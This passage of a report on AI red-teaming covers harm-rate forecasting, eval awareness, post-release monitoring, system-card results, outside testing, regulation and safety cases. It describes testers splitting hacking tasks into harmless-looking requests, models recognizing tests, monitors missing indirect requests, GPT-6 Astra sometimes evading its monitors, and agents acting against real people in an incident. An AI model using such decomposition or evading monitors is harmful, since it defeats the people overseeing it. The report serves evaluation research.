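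Predicting the rates themselves was harder. In a preregistered test, the researchers' forecasts did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor overall. Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption difficult to beat. The forecasts did better than the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes. They also beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers corrected errors in this analysis after seeing the results, so it isn't firm confirmation.

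To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the source of the prompts were the same, but the rates still differed from those in actual use, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected cause. The result also suggests how much a safety test can miss if it runs the deployed model in a system that differs from the live product.

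Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. About 64% of the time, they could tell from the WildChat replays which of two models would misbehave more. This is better than guessing, but a regulator couldn't rely on it for a close decision.

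Replays still miss several kinds of harm:

- **Rare failures.** A catastrophic response that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For new kinds of misbehavior, even the search through 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000 responses.
- **Attackers who adapt.** The replay stops after one response, so nobody can follow up if the new model answers a question that the old one refused. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were mostly about common misbehavior.
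- **New uses.** People can't have asked the old model to use abilities or tools that only the new one has.
- **Hidden deception.** For some categories, the grader looks for dishonesty in the model's written reasoning and may miss it if the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

### Making tests more realistic

Researchers can also write tests that look more like real use. *StealthEval* describes one method, in which a probe scores each prompt from test-like to natural and a language model rewrites the test-like ones. Comparing the tested model's answers to both versions shows whether the appearance of a test affects its behavior. Rewriting can also change the request itself, so researchers need to check that the two versions are equally harmful.

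Adding convincing detail to a test may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* placed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. Whether the models recognized the test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions to reflect on their situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. This fix is easy but works only for tests that contain such instructions.

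AI agents are harder to test realistically, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate these systems' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. They then asked another model to pick the real record from a pair. Without extra information, the simulated record passed as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

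That is a strong result for coding tasks inside one company, but a different model might detect clues that this one missed. The imitation is also less reliable when a new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs to know what it will do. Even a realistic test can only reveal harms that its scenarios give the model a chance to cause.

### Monitoring after release

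Monitoring examines real conversations, so it doesn't depend on guessing what users will ask. OpenAI's logs showed the rise in extremist content that Challenging Prompts had missed. The company also says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. This count shows that monitoring finds some cases, but not what share of dangerous conversations it finds.

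Monitoring can also limit the damage from a failure. AISI's security staff discovered the July incident when they noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and they contained it within about an hour, but by then the agents had acted against real people. When OpenAI banned users for asking about biological weapons, some of them had already received accurate answers, and GAO's investigators got their plans despite account suspensions.

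Automated monitors can miss the same harmful requests as the models they watch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* finds that monitors mostly flag requests that would have failed anyway. They add the least protection against indirect requests, which Gemma answered most often. A developer who counts only flagged conversations would therefore underestimate the harm rate. To avoid this, the developer could also have people or a stronger grader check a random sample of unflagged conversations.

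Some harm also leaves little trace in a conversation. A user may not reveal what the information is for, or may split a project among several accounts or several companies' assistants. Monitors of AI agents often rely on an agent's written reasoning to understand what it is trying to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

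## How developers and regulators use red-team results

Developers keep most of their logs and monitoring data private, so outsiders usually learn how a model did in testing from the system card the developer publishes with it. Regulators have begun to require similar documents, and some developers use test results in formal arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

### Two system cards from September 2026

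Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic tested the model with single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. It also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, play users who steer a conversation toward harm over several turns. It ran the tests on the bare model, which software developers can use directly, and again with the instructions that the claude.ai website adds. Neither set of tests included the filters that Anthropic uses in production.

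| Test | Bare model | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single message: harmless responses | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Harmless requests, single message: refusals | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Self-harm, single message: harmless responses | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Self-harm, conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, conversations handled appropriately throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

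The website's instructions cut the share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, so a single figure for the model would be misleading. The length of the exchange matters even more for self-harm, where the model without those instructions responded well to 99.3% of single messages but in only 60% of conversations.

Anthropic called the results mixed. The bare model gave harmful responses about 74% more often than Fable 5 had. Most of the decline from Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test strictly, so some of these responses might pass under another standard.

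The results tables give margins of error but not the number of prompts. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals and the responses are independent, ±0.73 implies about 3,600 responses from the bare model, and ±0.08 implies about 28,000 from the same model with the website's instructions. Anthropic may have used very different numbers of prompts or calculated the margins another way. The 0% refusal rate has no margin, and without the number of prompts, readers can't calculate an upper bound for it.

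OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Its main safety test is the latest version of Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult conversations that had poorly predicted the size of changes in real use. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and concludes that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in every category.

OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks and reported 95% intervals. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that those models' low scores were therefore expected. Choosing prompts this way makes the new model's improvement look larger than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all attacks, independently of each other. On a test made only of attacks that beat the older model, the older model would fail every time and the newer one 10% of the time. OpenAI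 partly addressed a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran a separate test in which attackers could adapt, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

OpenAI revised the card after publication. On September 9 it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It later corrected scores on a health test it had run with the wrong configuration. By November 17 it had a newer flagship model with its own card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

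Both companies judge new models mainly against older ones. Anthropic had likewise described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. A series of such comparisons can hide a gradual decline. If each of four releases gave harmful responses a fifth more often than the one before, the rate would roughly double, even though each increase might look minor. Anthropic's chapter on harmful requests doesn't give a rate of harmful responses at which the company would have held back Fable 5.1.

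### What outside testers added

Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed what the model had done in all 11. In ten cases, the testers had divided a hacking task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with help from a weaker model.

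Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and it expects that less capable models could do as well without Fable 5.1. That prediction may be true, but Anthropic could have tested it by giving testers the same tasks and only the weaker model.

Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on none of the harmful queries and two of the others. These exact counts are easier to interpret than the rates in Anthropic's main tables.

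SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clear example of an outside test changing a product. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. An early version rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening when its separate biological filters were disabled. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

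### Nine earlier disclosures

Kaur reviewed nine public documents, published between 2023 and 2025, about leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result across the nine included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents included enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another, for example because many prompts shared a template.

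Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents are older than the September 2026 cards, which give more margins of error. But a margin of error does not replace the counts, as Anthropic's tables show. Readers can use the counts to recalculate the interval, combine results from several tests and check whether a difference could be due to chance.

Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each category of harm. The entries include the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the responses sampled per prompt and the strongest claim that the result supports. Developers already have the counts and could publish them now. Kaur says that they also have all the other necessary data, but one entry is how often the attack would succeed against a safe model, which Kaur admits is difficult to estimate.

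### How practitioners choose testers, harms and stopping points

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, draws on interviews with people who attack language models, some as a job and others out of curiosity. It describes a mostly manual craft that people learn by trial and error and from techniques others share. A red team's results therefore depend on who its members are and whom they learn from, which published figures such as prompt counts don't capture.

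*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* focuses on people who build and evaluate red-teaming datasets. When these practitioners thought about risk, they tended to leave out the context of a conversation, the kind of interaction and who the user was. A dataset can cover every category of risk with blunt, single-message requests and still miss the long conversations about self-harm that Fable 5.1 handled badly.

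When to stop testing is harder to study, because reports usually give the time spent without explaining why it was enough. Microsoft's red team says the work is never finished and recommends repeated rounds of breaking and fixing a system.

Release schedules often limit the time for red-teaming. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. This schedule left enough time to find and repair one serious weakness, but little time to look for others in the repaired version.

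A red team could decide when to stop testing by how often it still finds new kinds of successful attack. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple way to estimate this during their wartime codebreaking. If 12 of a team's 100 successful attacks are each the only one of their kind, the chance that its next success will be of a new kind is roughly 12%, so stopping would be premature. A low figure would show only that the team had exhausted its own ideas, because the estimate assumes that later attacks come from the same source.

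### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. These obligations have applied since August 2025.

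The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to:

- make their evaluations scientifically rigorous, and try as hard to draw out dangerous behavior as a realistic attacker would;
- test whether safeguards hold up under attack, including jailbreaks;
- have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators;
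- give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model, states when the justification would stop holding, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The requirement to provide random examples is useful because a regulator can read them and see what the developer's judge counted as harmful. But the code sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

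California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specifically require red-teaming, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its results could be penalized.

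China has set numerical standards. In its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the country's cybersecurity standards committee asks companies to test a model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

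This rule is much easier to check than the EU's, and it covers over-refusal. But a model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which would be alarming if all 15 were about biological weapons. The forbidden subjects also include political content that the government considers subversive, so a high score partly measures censorship.

The United States also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, under an executive order issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

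### Where red-team results fit into a safety case

The EU code requires developers to justify their release decisions, which is close to requiring a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. A red-team result can support one of the smaller claims, but the argument also needs premises that the test didn't establish.

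Suppose that a developer wants to claim that its assistant won't give criminals serious help with hacking, and its evidence is a test like Trajectory Labs' 74 hours without a universal jailbreak. The argument would need at least these premises:

- **The tasks represent the threat.** The testers tried to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. Criminals may want help with other things.
- **The testers had enough skill and time.** A longer test might have found a way through.
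- **The judgments are right.** Somebody has to decide whether help given in harmless-looking pieces counts as a failure.
- **The public gets the version that was tested.** A later change to the filters or instructions could weaken it.
- **The developer will notice and stop attacks that get through.** OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.
- **The remaining risk is acceptable.** No test can settle this, because it depends on how much harm society should tolerate in return for the benefits.

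If the developer is 90% sure of each premise, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only 53% sure that all six are true (0.9<sup>6</sup>). The main claim might still be true if one premise is false, but this argument would no longer support it. More red-teaming would strengthen the evidence for the first two premises but add little for the last three.

Kaur suggests that it may be possible to calculate the most confidence that each piece of evidence could add to a safety case, and to reject any case that claims more than its evidence can support. Kaur isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments, and leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence.

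A safety case can itself become a formality, as other industries have found. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have caught. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer who writes a safety case after deciding to release a model could likewise assume from the start that the model is safe.

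### Three views of its value

Supporters of safety cases consider red-teaming a sound part of the argument, even though it proves nothing on its own. Engineers in every field rely on imperfect tests, and no other evidence shows so directly what a skilled attacker can do. Once the developer writes down the premises, critics can challenge them one at a time. Recent practice partly supports this view. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's test. After incidents during hacking evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". But the chapters on harmful requests in the two September cards don't connect their results to an explicit standard of acceptable harm, so readers have to construct most of the argument themselves.

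A stricter view is that red-teaming can only demonstrate failures. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This applies even more strongly to an AI assistant, because an attacker chooses the input and will look for whatever the testers missed. On this view, red-teaming is useful because it produces a list of things to repair, and developers learn nothing from a test that finds no failures. SecureBio's report fits the first of these claims well, since its most valuable finding was a failure.

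The second half is too strong, because a large enough clean result puts an upper bound on a harm rate. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are also some evidence against the idea that anyone can break Fable 5.1's safeguards in an afternoon. Anthropic says it doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

The harshest critics say that red-teaming, as companies practice it, reassures people more than it informs them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that exercises differed widely in purpose, methods and what happened to the results. It concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue that red-teaming works best for well-defined problems and can't provide accountability on its own. They want it used alongside outside audits, assessments of a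 system's effects and a say for the people affected. Otherwise, if a company announces that hundreds of experts attacked its model, the public will take that to mean the model is safe.

The recent cards don't fit the harshest version of this criticism. A company interested only in reassurance wouldn't publish that its bare model mishandled 40% of simulated conversations about self-harm. The criticism is more convincing about accountability, which requires outsiders who can check the results and act on them. Missing counts make the results difficult to check, and outside testers can report a problem but usually can't delay a release.

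### Developers testing their own products

Developers have a commercial interest in good results and make most of the decisions that affect them. They choose the prompts and the judge, and Wan and colleagues showed that a different judge can change which of two models looks safer. They also decide when to replace or drop a test. Anthropic introduced a new test of influence operations for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Both had reasonable grounds, but each change interrupts the record outsiders would use to follow a trend. Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparing success rates apply even when all the figures come from one company.

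Developers also interpret unwelcome results. When tested on running a manipulative influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Those are good reasons for doubt, but both were true of the test before anyone saw the score. If a company decides in advance what each result would mean, readers don't have to wonder whether it would have raised the same objections to a favorable result.

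Kaur recommends that developers register their categories of harm, sampling plans and decision rules before testing, and that independent bodies keep some prompts secret so that nobody can train models on them. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to assess whether a test's design can support the developer's claim, because better statistics can't remove a conflict of interest.

It is difficult for a tester to be independent of a developer while relying on it for access. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it a version with some filters disabled, which an uninvited tester couldn't have obtained. A tester who needs that access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The EU code reduces this dependence somewhat, since signatories agree to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the developer still chooses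 the evaluators.
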